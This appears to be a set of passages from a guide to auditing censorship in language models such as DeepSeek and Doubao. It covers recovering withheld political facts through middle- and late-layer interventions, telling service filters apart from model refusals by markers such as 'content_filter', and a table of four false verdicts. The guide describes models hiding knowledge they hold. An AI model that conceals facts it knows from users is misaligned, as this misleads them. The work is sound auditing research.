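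Suppose the 18 withheld facts recovered by the middle-depth intervention don't overlap with the 16 recovered by the late one. Two random lists of these sizes drawn from the 42 withheld facts would share about seven, so the lack of overlap suggests that the model routes some questions in the middle layers and blocks others near the output. The evidence would be more convincing if the lists also differed by subject, for instance with protests on one and Party leaders on the other. The tester should repeat the test with new replies, because facts close to the five-in-eight threshold can move on or off a list by chance. The eight facts that no method recovers could be a third group that post-training erased.

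### Four false verdicts

Even when the arithmetic is right, the verdict can be wrong if the tester attributes a service's filter to the model. Filters often leave traces in the data the service sends. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* shows DeepSeek's developer interface returning the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek's chat service normally marked finished replies with "stop" and blocked ones with "content_filter". Doubao's filter is harder to detect because it inserts "Sorry, I can't answer your question" as if it were an ordinary reply.

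To check for guessing, the tester can also ask the fine-tuned chat model about the 12 facts that the base model lacks. If the chat model states several, it may be guessing, or the base model may have known more than the first test showed. If it states none, guessing is probably rare, but with only 12 facts the true rate could still be as high as 24%.

| False verdict | Cause | Sign that reveals it |
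|---|---|---|
| "Training made the model refuse" | A service filter blocked the question or the reply | An error code, a reply that disappears partway, or a normal answer from the same weights run locally |
| "The model knows the facts" | A probe detected the topic | The probe gives the same result for an invented crackdown, and can't predict the date or the names |
| "The fact came back" | A lucky guess | The model does as well on facts that the base model lacks, or gives the same answer for other events |
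| "The facts are gone" | The intervention was too strong | Control facts disappear as well, or the missing facts appear at a lower strength |
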